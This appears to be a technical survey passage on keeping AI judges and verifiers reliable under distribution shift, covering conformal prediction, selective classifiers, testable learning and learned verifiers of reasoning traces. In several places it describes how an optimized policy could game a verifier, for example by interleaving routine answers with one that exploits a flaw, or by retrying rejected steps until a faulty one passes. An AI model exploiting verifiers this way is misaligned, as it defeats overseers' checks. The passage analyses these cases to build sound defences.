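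Developers can distort a leaderboard even if the only feedback they get is the final scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to Chatbot Arena.

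Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from the site. When they increased the share of this data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model would probably show much of this gain on new prompts from the same site too, because it had adapted to that kind of prompt and not to particular test examples. No method for protecting a test set can show whether it became better for other uses.

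### When the policy changes the population

Recht and colleagues separate the effect of reusing a test set from the effect of changing the population, and the same can be done for a judge. Let S be the test set, D the reference policy's distribution and D′ the optimized policy's distribution. The judge's error rate on D′ exceeds its measured rate on S by

(error on D − error on S) + (error on D′ − error on D).

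Thresholdout, the Ladder and the mutual-information bound all limit the first difference. Their proofs treat S as a random sample from D and show how far an average over S can be from the average over D. Unlimited test data would eliminate the first difference but leave the second unchanged.

A policy can make the second difference large without using the test set. If a developer tests a verifier once, freezes it and then trains a policy against it, the verdicts used in training carry no information about the test labels, so I is zero. The measured error rate is then an unbiased estimate for the reference policy, even if every solution the trained policy writes is wrong and the verifier accepts it.

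In principle, the developer can still use the old test set to estimate the judge's error rate on the new policy's outputs, if D covers those outputs and each error is weighted by its likelihood ratio. But the developer must know the ratios, and Thresholdout accepts only functions with values between 0 and 1. If the ratios go up to 100, the developer has to divide the weighted errors by 100 before querying Thresholdout and multiply the answer by 100 afterwards. An answer accurate to within 1 percentage point then becomes accurate only to within 100 percentage points, which is useless for an error rate.

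## Conformal prediction when a model designs its own test inputs

Conformal prediction can use likelihood ratios to correct for a change in the population, even when a model fitted to the old data chooses the new inputs. Much of the work on this problem concerns protein design. An engineer measures the fitness (some useful property, such as how brightly a protein fluoresces) of perhaps a hundred protein sequences, fits a regression model to the measurements, and uses it to propose a sequence with higher predicted fitness. Laboratory tests are expensive, so the engineer wants an interval that contains the new protein's true fitness with, say, 90% probability. In this example, the regression model is the judge and the design procedure is the policy.

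For a 90% interval, split conformal prediction uses roughly the 90th percentile of the model's absolute errors on held-out sequences as the margin of error. This works for another sequence from the same source because its error is equally likely to have any rank among the held-out errors. But picking a sequence for its high prediction also favors overestimates, so a designed sequence's error tends to be among the largest. Suppose true fitness and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If an engineer picks the sequence with the highest prediction out of 1,000, the 90% interval contains its true fitness only about 20% of the time.

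### Weights for a known shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to keep conformal prediction's coverage guarantee when test inputs come from a new distribution. Their method assumes that this distribution is known and fixed in advance, and that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

Imagine shuffling the new example in with the n calibration examples. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the new one. After a shift, the new one is more likely to be an example that the new distribution favours. The probability that it is example i is

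w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)),

where w is the likelihood ratio of the new input distribution to the old one. The method gives each old error this probability as its weight. Because the new error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest error at which the running total of the weights reaches 1 − α.

Suppose the errors on nine calibration sequences are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the target is 80% coverage. The ordinary threshold is the eighth-smallest error, 0.8. Now suppose the design procedure favours unusual sequences, which the model predicts less well. The six sequences with the smallest errors have a ratio of 0.5, and the other three have a ratio of 2. If the new sequence also has a ratio of 2, the ratios add up to 11. The running total is 7/11, or 64%, at an error of 0.8, and 9/11, or 82%, at 0.9, so the threshold rises to 0.9. If the new sequence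 has a ratio of 3, the nine calibration errors have only 9/12 of the total weight, or 75%, so the threshold is infinite and the interval contains every possible fitness value. This happens whenever the new sequence's weight exceeds α.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. When they resampled the test data to create a shift, the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and the correct weights restored it to 90.8%. However, coverage varied more between trials because weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set from n to about n/M, where M is again the second moment of the likelihood ratio.

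### When the data determine the shift

An engineer with plenty of measurements can fit the model to one part of the data and calibrate on the rest. Fixing the model also fixes the design distribution, so the weights above apply. With only a hundred measurements, the engineer would rather use all of them for both fitting and calibration.

Full conformal prediction tries every candidate value y for the new protein's fitness. For each one, it adds the new sequence to the data with the label y and measures the error on every example with a model fitted to all the others. It keeps y if the new example's error is not unusually large. But the design distribution depends on the same data, which the fixed-shift theorem does not allow. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022).

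To find the weight of measured sequence i, they consider what would have happened if it had been the designed one. The engineer would have fitted the model to the other n − 1 measured sequences and the new one with label y. The weight is proportional to

(probability that a model fitted to all the examples except i leads to the design xᵢ) / (probability of xᵢ under the original sampling).

The same formula gives the new sequence's weight, using the model the engineer actually fitted. With a fixed shift, every numerator comes from one design distribution, but here each example has its own, and for the measured sequences that distribution also changes with y.

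The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for any regression model and any number of measurements, provided that the design procedure does not depend on the order of the data and never proposes a sequence that the original sampling could not have produced. A direct approach takes a lot of computation. With 96 measured sequences and 111 candidate values of y, it fits 97 models for each value, or 10,767 in all. For ridge regression, a common form of linear regression, the predictions change linearly with y, so 97 fits are enough.

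### Coverage and width in the protein experiments

Fannjiang and colleagues used data on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. An earlier study had measured all 8,192 combinations of these differences, so they knew the true fitness of every possible design. They fitted ridge regression to 96, 192 or 384 random sequences, then drew a design with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness). At λ = 0 every sequence is equally likely, and a larger λ means stronger optimization.

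For blue fluorescence, most sequences had a fitness below 0.5, while many designs at λ = 4 or more reached about 1.5. The 90% intervals stayed valid and were only slightly conservative, with coverage of at most 92.4% in any setting. But they widened as λ grew. With 96 measurements at λ = 4, and with 96 or 192 at λ = 6, many intervals spanned the whole range of fitness in the data set, so they did not help the engineer narrow down a design's fitness.

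The intervals also helped show how far to optimize. For red fluorescence, predicted fitness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 an interval's lower end became less likely to exceed the true fitness of one of the parent proteins.

A second experiment had over eight million labelled sequences for the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, so the data could be split. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Almost no sets were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were infinite at λ = 7.

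### Several rounds of design

Engineers usually measure the new protein, refit the model and design another. Each design then depends on all the earlier ones, and the one-round weights are no longer correct. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the method to this case. Given the examples without their order, the probability that example i came last is

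(total probability of all orderings that end with i) / (total probability of all orderings).

Conformal prediction with these weights has valid coverage for any joint distribution with a density. If the examples are exchangeable, all orderings are equally likely and every weight is 1/(n + 1). The fixed-shift and one-round weights are also special cases.

In general, the formula requires the probability of every ordering of the examples, and 33 examples have about 10^37 orderings. Protein design requires fewer probabilities because the initial sequences are a random sample, so their order doesn't matter and only the assignment of examples to design rounds does. With 32 initial sequences, the fifth design still involves 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37 assignments, or about 52 million, and each can require a new model. By the tenth design, there are about five quadrillion assignments.

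Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors for the last few rounds. With two rounds, the fifth design needs 1,332 assignments (36 × 37). The theorem covers only the exact weights, so the evidence for this shortcut comes from experiments. On the same fluorescence data, with 32 initial sequences and λ = 8, the two-round version kept coverage above the target for all five designs. Ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round method both fell below the target. Where the one-round method fell below it, the two-round intervals were wider. With a neural network as the regression model, keeping three or four rounds maintained coverage for ten designs, but some intervals were infinite. In other experiments, capping the probability of the most favoured inputs prevented infinite intervals without losing coverage.

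### Sets that are valid but uninformative

An infinite interval always contains the true value, so it counts toward coverage. If half of a method's intervals are infinite, the other half can miss 20% of the time and overall coverage will still be 90%. Developers therefore need to know how wide the intervals are as well as how often they contain the true value.

For a verifier, the counterpart of an infinite interval is the set {pass, fail}. The likelihood ratio averages 1 over the reference policy's outputs, so the ratios of 1,000 calibration solutions add up to about 1,000. At a 90% target, a new solution then gets {pass, fail} whenever its own ratio exceeds about 111, regardless of the verifier's score. By the earlier formula for best-of-n ratios, this happens to about 45% of solutions selected by best-of-200 and 89% of those selected by best-of-1,000.

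Training can produce such ratios through small changes in a policy's token probabilities. Language models write text in short pieces called tokens, and the probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training makes each of 500 tokens 1% more probable, the solution becomes 145 times as probable. The weighted method would then send it to a person for review.

### Long-run coverage on any sequence

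Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach that needs no likelihood ratios. Their method makes one prediction at a time, learns the true label after each one, and adjusts its error level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the level used for prediction t, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and the step size γ = 0.005 that they used, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

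The guarantee has a short proof. If the level falls below 0, the method returns a set with every possible label, which cannot miss, so the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change after T predictions is γ times the sum of the terms (α − errₜ), so that sum is bounded too. If the level starts at 0.1, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 181/T. This bound is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 predictions, but after 100 it is 181 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

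The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds even if an opponent picks each input after seeing all the earlier sets. However, the bound does not limit which predictions are wrong. A policy could write nine routine solutions that the verifier judges correctly, then one that exploits a flaw in the verifier, and repeat this indefinitely. The miss rate would be the guaranteed 10%, but if the developer uses only the tenth solution each time, the verifier could be wrong about every solution used.

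A method can meet a 90% coverage target without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the example of predicting the largest possible set in 90% of rounds and the smallest in the other 10%.

Strict control of the average miss rate can also make individual predictions less reliable. Sets with exactly 90% coverage in every round would average 100,000 misses over a million independent rounds, with a standard deviation of 300. The bound above allows a deviation of only 181, so the method must sometimes make sets too large or too small to offset earlier chance deviations. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this loss of reliability is unavoidable if a method must keep its average miss rate within a margin that shrinks faster than 1/√T on every sequence. If the margin shrinks more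 slowly, a method can do as well on independent data as split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor.

The weighted methods give a coverage probability for the next design, but like ordinary conformal coverage, it is an average and doesn't guarantee coverage for a particular protein. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at every input for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length.

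### Labels or known probabilities

The adaptive method needs the true label after every prediction. A protein laboratory may measure every design anyway, but a developer who had the correct label for every output would have little need for a judge. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that needs fewer labels because it either predicts or obtains the true label in each round. Over a million rounds, it obtains the label about 1% of the time. Its expected coverage falls short of the target by order T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds. But the inputs must be fixed in advance, so the guarantee does not cover a policy that adapts to the judge's verdicts.

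The weighted methods need no label for the new input, but they assume that its probabilities under the old and new distributions are known, at least up to a constant factor. Protein engineers often know both because they choose how to sample the initial sequences and the designs. A developer can also compute the probability of a text under the reference policy and the trained one. When the ratio of the two probabilities is unknown, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can estimate it. In the wing-noise experiment, which had only five input variables, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage. However, the theorem does not cover estimated weights, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the ratio must be known exactly or approximated well for coverage to be correct.

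The weighted methods also assume that the shift does not change the distribution of labels for a given input. This is reasonable for the brightness of a protein or the correctness of a mathematical proof, neither of which depends on who made it or why. It is less safe for human ratings. If users tire of a style that a policy has learned to overuse, they will rate the same reply lower than they did in the calibration data, and no weighting of the old ratings can correct for that.

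## Classifiers that may decline to judge unfamiliar inputs

The weighted conformal methods require the likelihood ratio of each output, but a judge that may abstain can work without it. Such a judge is called a selective classifier, and the one in *SCOPE* is an example. Most selective classifiers decide what to refuse from the training data alone. This gives little protection against an optimizer, because a policy that has found one wrong solution the judge accepts can write that solution every time. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can limit its errors on inputs from any source if it also sees those inputs, without labels, before it decides which ones to judge.

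### Labelled data from one source, test inputs from any

The learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution P, such as the reference policy's solutions, and fits an ordinary classifier h to them. An adversary who knows P, the correct labels, h and the learner's algorithm then chooses n test inputs, and may repeat an input any number of times. The learner sees the test inputs without their labels and picks a set S of inputs to judge. It uses h to judge inputs in S and abstains on the rest.

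With high probability, the learner keeps two promises:

- It gives a wrong verdict on at most a share ε of the test inputs.
- It would abstain on at most a share ε of a fresh batch from P.

It is easy to limit only errors or only abstentions, since a learner that always abstains makes no errors and one that never abstains meets any limit on abstentions. The theorem assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class of VC dimension d and is the same for the training and test inputs. An abstention means only that the labelled data do not determine the correct label, unlike a rejection in one-sided learning, where a verifier must reject every faulty argument.

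The error guarantee limits wrong verdicts to a fraction ε of the whole batch, including inputs on which the judge abstains. If ε is 5% and the judge abstains on 95% of the batch, every verdict it gives could be wrong.

### The Rejectron algorithm

The algorithm that keeps these promises is called Rejectron.

1. Fit h to the labelled examples, and let S contain every possible input.
2. Among the classifiers in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs in S. Call it c.
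3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, remove from S every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and judge the inputs in S with h.

Step 2 is an ordinary training problem. The learner labels each test input in S with the opposite of h's verdict, adds n + 1 copies of each training example labeled with h's verdict, and looks for the classifier with the fewest errors. Disagreeing with h on one training example adds n + 1 errors, which is more than a classifier could avoid by disagreeing with h on all n test inputs.

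The error guarantee holds because the correct rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If h misjudged more than a fraction ε of the test inputs without abstaining on them, the algorithm could have picked the correct rule as c, so it would not have stopped.

For the abstention promise, note that Rejectron never refuses a training example. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and S depends only on h and at most 1/ε other classifiers. This limits the number of possible sets S enough that one containing all n training examples probably contains most fresh draws from P as well. The share of such draws that the judge refuses is at most about

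2d·log₂(2n)/(εn).

The two guaranteed limits are equal when ε is about √(2d·log₂(2n)/n). For d = 1 and n = 10,000, that is about 5%. The developer can lower ε to 1%, but this raises the limit on abstentions to 29%.

When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, an ordinary classifier's error falls roughly as d/n, where d is the VC dimension of the class and n is the number of labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that under a shift, no learner can beat the much slower rate of √(d/n) for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. For a class of VC dimension one billion, reaching an ε of 5% would take about 37 trillion labelled examples.

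Guarantees are weaker when no rule in the class is always correct. If the best rule errs on up to 2% of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error and abstention rates are both below 5%.

### A judge that sees only length

Suppose a judge sees only the length of an answer, and an answer is good if and only if its word count reaches some unknown threshold. Among 1,000 labelled answers from P, the longest bad answer has 180 words, the shortest good one has 220, and none has more than 500. Any threshold from 181 to 220 fits these answers equally well. Training sets the judge's threshold at 200, but the true threshold is 215.

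A policy with all this information writes 1,000 answers. Of these, 600 have 210 words, so they are bad but would pass. Another 20 have 190 words, and 380 have 1,000 words. The developer sets ε to 5%.

A threshold of 220 agrees with h on every training answer but disagrees with it on the 600 answers of 210 words. Rejectron therefore refuses all answers of 200 to 219 words. No training answer fell in this range, so the judge will probably refuse few answers from P. The largest remaining disagreement is with a threshold of 181, which would pass the 20 answers of 190 words. These are 2% of the batch, so Rejectron stops there and keeps h's verdict, which fails them. If the true threshold had been 185, these 20 verdicts would have been wrong, which the error promise allows.

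The judge passes the 1,000-word answers, although the training data has no labels for answers that long, because every threshold that fits the data passes them. If very long answers are bad, no threshold describes quality correctly and the guarantee does not apply. The developer could instead use a class of intervals, in which good answers have both a minimum and a maximum length. An interval from 200 to 500 words fits the training data as well as one from 200 to 2,000, but the two classify 380 test answers differently, so Rejectron abstains on those answers. A richer class of rules is more likely to include a correct one, but it also makes the judge abstain more often.

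### What the learner needs and what it may refuse

Rejectron needs a batch of outputs to determine where the test inputs concentrate, so it can't judge a single output as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues showed the value of using a batch in an experiment with eight handwritten letters. They took one misclassified example of each letter, made 3,000 near-copies of it by changing a single pixel, and mixed the copies with ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a neural network that decides when to abstain without using the test set, misclassified the copies. A simplified version of the researchers' method trained a second classifier to distinguish training letters from test letters, and abstained on whatever was clearly a test letter. It made few errors and abstained on few ordinary letters.

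The requirement is easier to meet in reinforcement learning, which already produces outputs in batches. Because the theorem covers every possible batch at once, a developer can rerun Rejectron on the new outputs after each policy update using the same labelled examples, whereas a held-out test would need new labels. But the set S from one batch does not protect against a policy that later adapts to S.

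*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a batch but requires labels. Inputs arrive one at a time, some from a clean distribution and others from an adversary, and the learner sees the correct label after each one. If the learner knows the clean distribution and d is 1, it makes at most 32 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and abstains on an average of at most two clean inputs, however many inputs the adversary injects. If it doesn't know the clean distribution, mistakes and clean abstentions can both grow as √(dT) over T rounds, even when the adversary fixes its inputs in advance.

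Neither guarantee limits how often Rejectron abstains on an optimized policy's outputs. If the policy's likelihood ratio to the reference policy never exceeds B, the judge abstains at most B times as often on its outputs as on the reference policy's, by the same argument that bounded false acceptances. A judge that abstains on 1% of the reference policy's outputs therefore abstains on at most 10% under best-of-10. For any policy, the abstention rate rises by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of outputs. If the optimized policy mostly writes things the reference policy almost never writes, this distance is close to 1, and the judge may abstain on everything.

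Whether abstaining is acceptable depends on how large its penalty is. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention. Distribution shift then raises the usual bound on the loss by at most that penalty multiplied by the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. If having a person check an output carries a tenth of the penalty for a wrong verdict, even a complete shift, where the distance is 1, adds at most a tenth of the penalty for an error per output.

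### Testing the batch for a harmful shift

Rejectron has to find the classifier with the fewest errors, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) allows a cruder response, in which the learner accepts or rejects the whole test batch. The learner must accept if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution.

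Checking directly whether the two distributions are the same would take far too much data. For 100 yes-or-no features, testing whether a distribution is uniform takes on the order of 2^50 samples, or about a quadrillion. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) tests only for differences that some rule in a given class can detect. This takes on the order of d/ε² samples, where d is the class's VC dimension.

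The main test in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* compares the moments of the training and test inputs, which are the averages of the features and of products of up to k features. With 100 yes-or-no features and k = 4, there are about four million moments. If any of them differs too much between training and test inputs, the learner rejects the test batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies each test input by the polynomial's sign.

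Matching moments are enough if the correct rule lies between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the training distribution. The squared gap is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments and is also small on the test distribution. The same is true of the squared difference between the fitted polynomial and either bounding polynomial. A polynomial that fits the rule well on the training inputs therefore also fits it well on the test inputs.

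This makes learning efficient for halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, but only if the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. The test can also reject a batch because of a tiny, harmless shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) fixes this by removing outliers from the test data, and uses the same technique to abstain on individual inputs efficiently. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the whole-batch approach to neural networks of any fixed depth, again under conditions on the training distribution.

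Rejecting whole batches is no easier than abstaining on single inputs if the training distribution can be anything. Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) by converting any learner that rejects batches into one that abstains on single inputs. A learner that rejects a batch has distinguished test inputs from training inputs. The proof amplifies this ability to find regions that contain almost only test inputs, and the new learner abstains there. Learning halfspaces with either kind of abstention is therefore at least as hard as a problem that computer scientists have long failed to solve efficiently. The difficulty disappears if, before seeing the test batch, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

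When the training distribution is known, abstaining on individual inputs has become much faster. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that pass an input if it meets all the conditions on at least one of s lists. The running time is the number of features raised to an exponent that now grows as the square of log s, whereas before it grew roughly as √s.

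When no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee depends on λ, the smallest total of training error and test error that any single rule achieves. Earlier methods guaranteed an error of at most λ plus the best training error in the class, plus ε. If the best rule errs on 2% of each distribution, that bound is 6% plus ε. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) lowers it to λ + ε, or 4% plus ε. Its method requires the learned classifier h to disagree with each rule f on the test inputs at most as often as f errs on the training data, plus ε. Since h can be wrong only where it disagrees with f or where f is wrong, its test error is at most f's training error plus f's test error plus ε.

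The learner can check this condition without test labels, but it can't measure λ, which depends on them. If a policy finds outputs on which even the best rule is wrong, λ can approach 1. The test may still accept the batch if no rule in the class can distinguish these outputs from ordinary ones.

### Protection against a fixed set of changes

An older approach never abstains and needs no test batch, but it limits what the adversary can do. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) assume that the adversary may replace an input x, drawn from P, with any member of a set U(x) fixed in advance. For an image, U(x) might contain every picture whose pixels differ only slightly from those of x. For all but a share ε of inputs, the learner's verdict must be right on every member of U(x).

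A finite VC dimension is enough to learn such a classifier, but some classes require an improper learner, which may return a classifier from outside the class. The proof uses a class of VC dimension 1 in which the right label for every training input is "pass". Each classifier in the class wrongly fails a few variations of certain inputs, and no two classifiers fail the same variation. A learner that must choose from this class can avoid classifiers with errors near the training inputs, but it can't rule out errors near inputs it hasn't seen. A majority vote of three classifiers from the class is right everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong on any variation, but the vote does not belong to the class.

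Montasser and colleagues prove that a suitable majority vote works for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of U, though the number of examples it needs may grow exponentially with the VC dimension. If each U(x) has at most k members, another bound on the number of examples grows only slightly faster than log k, so it stays manageable even when the list of variations is long. For example, replacing each of 100 words with one of ten synonyms gives 10^100 versions of a text, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 230.

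U(x) is hard to define for free text, because the guarantee is useful only if every member of U(x) deserves the same verdict as x. Changing one pixel in an image of a letter rarely turns it into another letter. But changing "<" to ">" can make a correct proof wrong, while a complete rewrite can leave it correct. The set of all texts within a few edits of x therefore includes both right and wrong solutions, and defining the set of all rewrites that preserve correctness would require a reliable judge. An optimized policy also need not start from a reference output. If U(x) contains every possible text to allow for this, a classifier is robust only if it gives every text the same verdict.

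## Verifiers of reasoning that must reject every faulty argument

Balcan and colleagues study verifiers that need no list of the changes an adversary may make. Their strongest verifiers read step-by-step solutions. The policy may write any solution to a given problem, and the verifier must reject every faulty one, though it may also reject some correct ones. The amount of training data needed depends mainly on which correct solutions the learner sees.

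A trace is a solution written as a list of at most T steps, each from a set Σ of possible steps. For each step in turn, the verifier decides whether it follows from the problem and the previous steps. The verifier accepts the trace if every step passes, and otherwise reports the first step that failed.

### Low error on a fixed distribution

A simple verifier is trained on traces from a distribution D, each labelled with its first faulty step or as having none. The verifier is right about a trace if it accepts a correct one or rejects a faulty one at exactly the first faulty step. It must be right about all but a share ε of new traces from D. The PAC formula for finite classes applies unchanged, so 1,847 labelled traces are enough for a class of 2^20 candidates (about a million) when ε and δ are both 1%. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of traces needed grows only as d·log T with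 trace length T.

This guarantee fails once a policy revises the rejected step and tries again, because the policy gets many attempts and its new steps may differ from those in training. Suppose a policy can generate 500 continuations at step 4 of a problem, all of them faulty, and the verifier wrongly passes five. A randomly chosen continuation has a 1% chance of passing. But the verifier reports that step 4 failed, so the policy replaces that step and tries again. After 100 different replacements, it has a 67% chance of having found one that passes, and after 496 it is certain to have found one.

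### Soundness on most problems

A trustable verifier must handle every possible trace, so only the problems are assumed to come from a distribution. For each problem x, a "gold standard reasoner", such as a solver program, supplies a set g(x) of correct traces. The verifier is sound on x if it accepts no trace outside g(x), and complete on x if it accepts every trace in g(x). With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, it must be sound and complete on all but a fraction ε of problems.

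Here ε is a fraction of problems, not traces. If ε is 1%, at most 1% of problems have any faulty trace that the verifier would accept, so a policy cannot exceed that rate even by sampling a million solutions to each problem or training against the verifier for months. With a simple verifier, by contrast, each extra sample is another chance of a false acceptance.

### When the learner sees every correct trace

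Suppose each problem has at most k correct traces and the learner sees all of them for every training problem. A solver that always makes the same choices produces one trace per problem, so k is 1.

The correct traces form a tree that starts at the problem. For 2x + 6 = 10, one trace might go through 2x = 4 to x = 2, and another through x + 3 = 5 to x = 2. The learner creates every negative example that follows this tree and then leaves it with one wrong step. If Σ contains 1,000 steps, 998 of them are wrong as a first step, and 999 are wrong after each of the two correct first steps. That makes 2,996 negative examples from one problem. Nobody has to label them, because every step outside the tree counts as faulty.

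These examples are enough to test a candidate verifier completely on that problem. Every faulty trace leaves the tree at some step, and the trace up to and including that step is one of the negative examples. Since the verifier checks each step in turn, a candidate that rejects all the negative examples also rejects every faulty trace, whatever comes after the first fault. With ten steps and 1,000 choices for each, there are 10^30 possible traces, but determining whether a candidate is sound and complete takes at most 20,000 checks when k = 2.

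The rest of the proof is the earlier PAC argument, with problems in place of traces. If a candidate verifier is unsound or incomplete on more than a fraction ε of problems, each training problem reveals this with probability greater than ε, so the formula for the sample size is the same.

For the class of 2^20 candidates, the required sample size is again 1,847, now counted in problems. The much stronger guarantee needs no more examples than the simple one, but each example contains far more information.

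Checking every possible reasoning step is infeasible in ordinary language. If a step is 20 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible steps, more than any computer can try.

This kind of verifier can also be as hard to learn as a solver. When k is 1, anyone with the verifier can solve the problem in at most T|Σ| checks by trying first steps until one passes, then second steps, and so on. This works because the verifier rejects every step that departs from the correct trace, including valid steps that don't lead to a solution.

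Balcan and colleagues therefore also define a weaker requirement, overall soundness, under which the verifier only has to reject faulty traces by the time they are finished. Checking can then be much easier than solving. One example is a logical formula that is satisfied by exactly one assignment of true and false to its variables, where each step sets one variable. Checking a finished assignment is easy, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory no efficient algorithm finds the right one. A verifier that rejected the first wrong value would reveal the assignment one variable at a time.

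### When the learner sees one random correct trace

Many problems have too many correct solutions to list. Suppose that the learner sees only one random correct trace for each training problem, and no faulty ones. Balcan and colleagues propose a cautious rule for this case:

1. Keep every candidate in H that accepts all the training traces.
2. Accept a new trace only if all the remaining candidates accept it.

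The resulting verifier is the intersection of the remaining candidates, so it accepts a trace only if all of them accept it. The true verifier is always one of them, because it accepts every correct trace and so is never removed in the first step. Since the true verifier rejects every faulty trace, the intersection does too. This argument uses no probability, and it holds for every problem, including problems unlike any in training, and for a training set of any size. With no data, the rule accepts only what every candidate in H accepts.

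Training data makes the verifier less strict. Each surviving candidate may wrongly reject a different small share of the correct traces, and the intersection rejects all of those shares together. To bound the total, consider any group of candidates that together reject more than a share r of correct traces. The whole group survives m random correct traces with probability below (1 − r)^m. H has 2^|H| possible groups, so with probability at least 1 − δ the survivors reject at most a share r once

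m ≥ (1/r)(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

The sample size now grows with |H| rather than its logarithm. For 2^20 candidates, with r and δ both 1%, the formula gives about 73 million traces.

The share r is an average over problems, so a verifier that rejects 1% of correct traces overall may still reject most of them for a few problems. However, it can reject more than 10% of the correct traces for at most 10% of problems.

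No algorithm can avoid the dependence on |H|. The lower bound uses a single problem, which in its simplest form has 20 steps with two options each, giving 2^20 traces. Exactly one trace is faulty. For each trace, the class H contains one candidate verifier that rejects only that trace.

The learner sees random correct traces, and any trace it has not seen could be the faulty one. A learner that must never accept a faulty trace can therefore accept only the traces it has seen. Accepting half of the correct traces takes about 727,000 random examples, and accepting 99% takes about 4.8 million.

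Allowing some risk of unsoundness helps little. Suppose the learner has seen a quarter of the traces, or 262,144, and must accept half of the correct ones. It must then accept at least 262,144 of the 786,432 traces it has not seen. The faulty trace is equally likely to be any of the unseen traces, so the learner accepts it with probability at least one third.

This class would need no data if only average error mattered. A verifier that accepts everything is wrong about one trace in a million when a policy writes traces at random, but an optimized policy could write the faulty one every time. A single labelled faulty trace would also have solved the learner's problem, as would a full list of the correct ones. The learner needs so many examples because it sees only random correct ones.

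*Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves a similar gap, between log|H| and |H| − 1, for the number of mistakes a verifier makes on an arbitrary sequence of traces.

### Rules that the learner can collect

Some large classes avoid this problem. Suppose there are 20 rules of inference, such as "add the same number to both sides" or "divide both sides by any number". Some are valid and others are not. The second, for example, fails when the number is zero. Each candidate verifier corresponds to a subset of the 20 rules and accepts a trace if every step uses a rule in its subset, so this class also has 2^20 members.

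In this setting, a learner following the cautious rule collects the rules that appear in the correct traces and accepts a new trace only if it uses no others. The verifier still judges a trace correctly when a policy combines the collected rules in ways that no training trace did.

The saving is possible because the intersection of two verifiers in this class is also in the class. A trace passes both exactly when it uses only rules that their subsets share. The learned verifier is therefore one of the 2^20 candidates, and it accepts every training trace. The ordinary PAC argument then applies, so 1,847 traces are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that the learned verifier rejects at most 1% of correct traces.

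| What the learner sees | What it gets, with 99% confidence | Examples for 2^20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Traces from D, with the first fault marked | Wrong about at most 1% of traces from D | 1,847 traces |
| Every correct trace for each problem | Sound and complete on 99% of problems | 1,847 problems |
| One random correct trace per problem, one-faulty-trace class | Always sound, rejects about 1% of correct traces | About 4.8 million traces |
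| One random correct trace per problem, subsets of 20 rules | Always sound, rejects at most 1% of correct traces | 1,847 traces |

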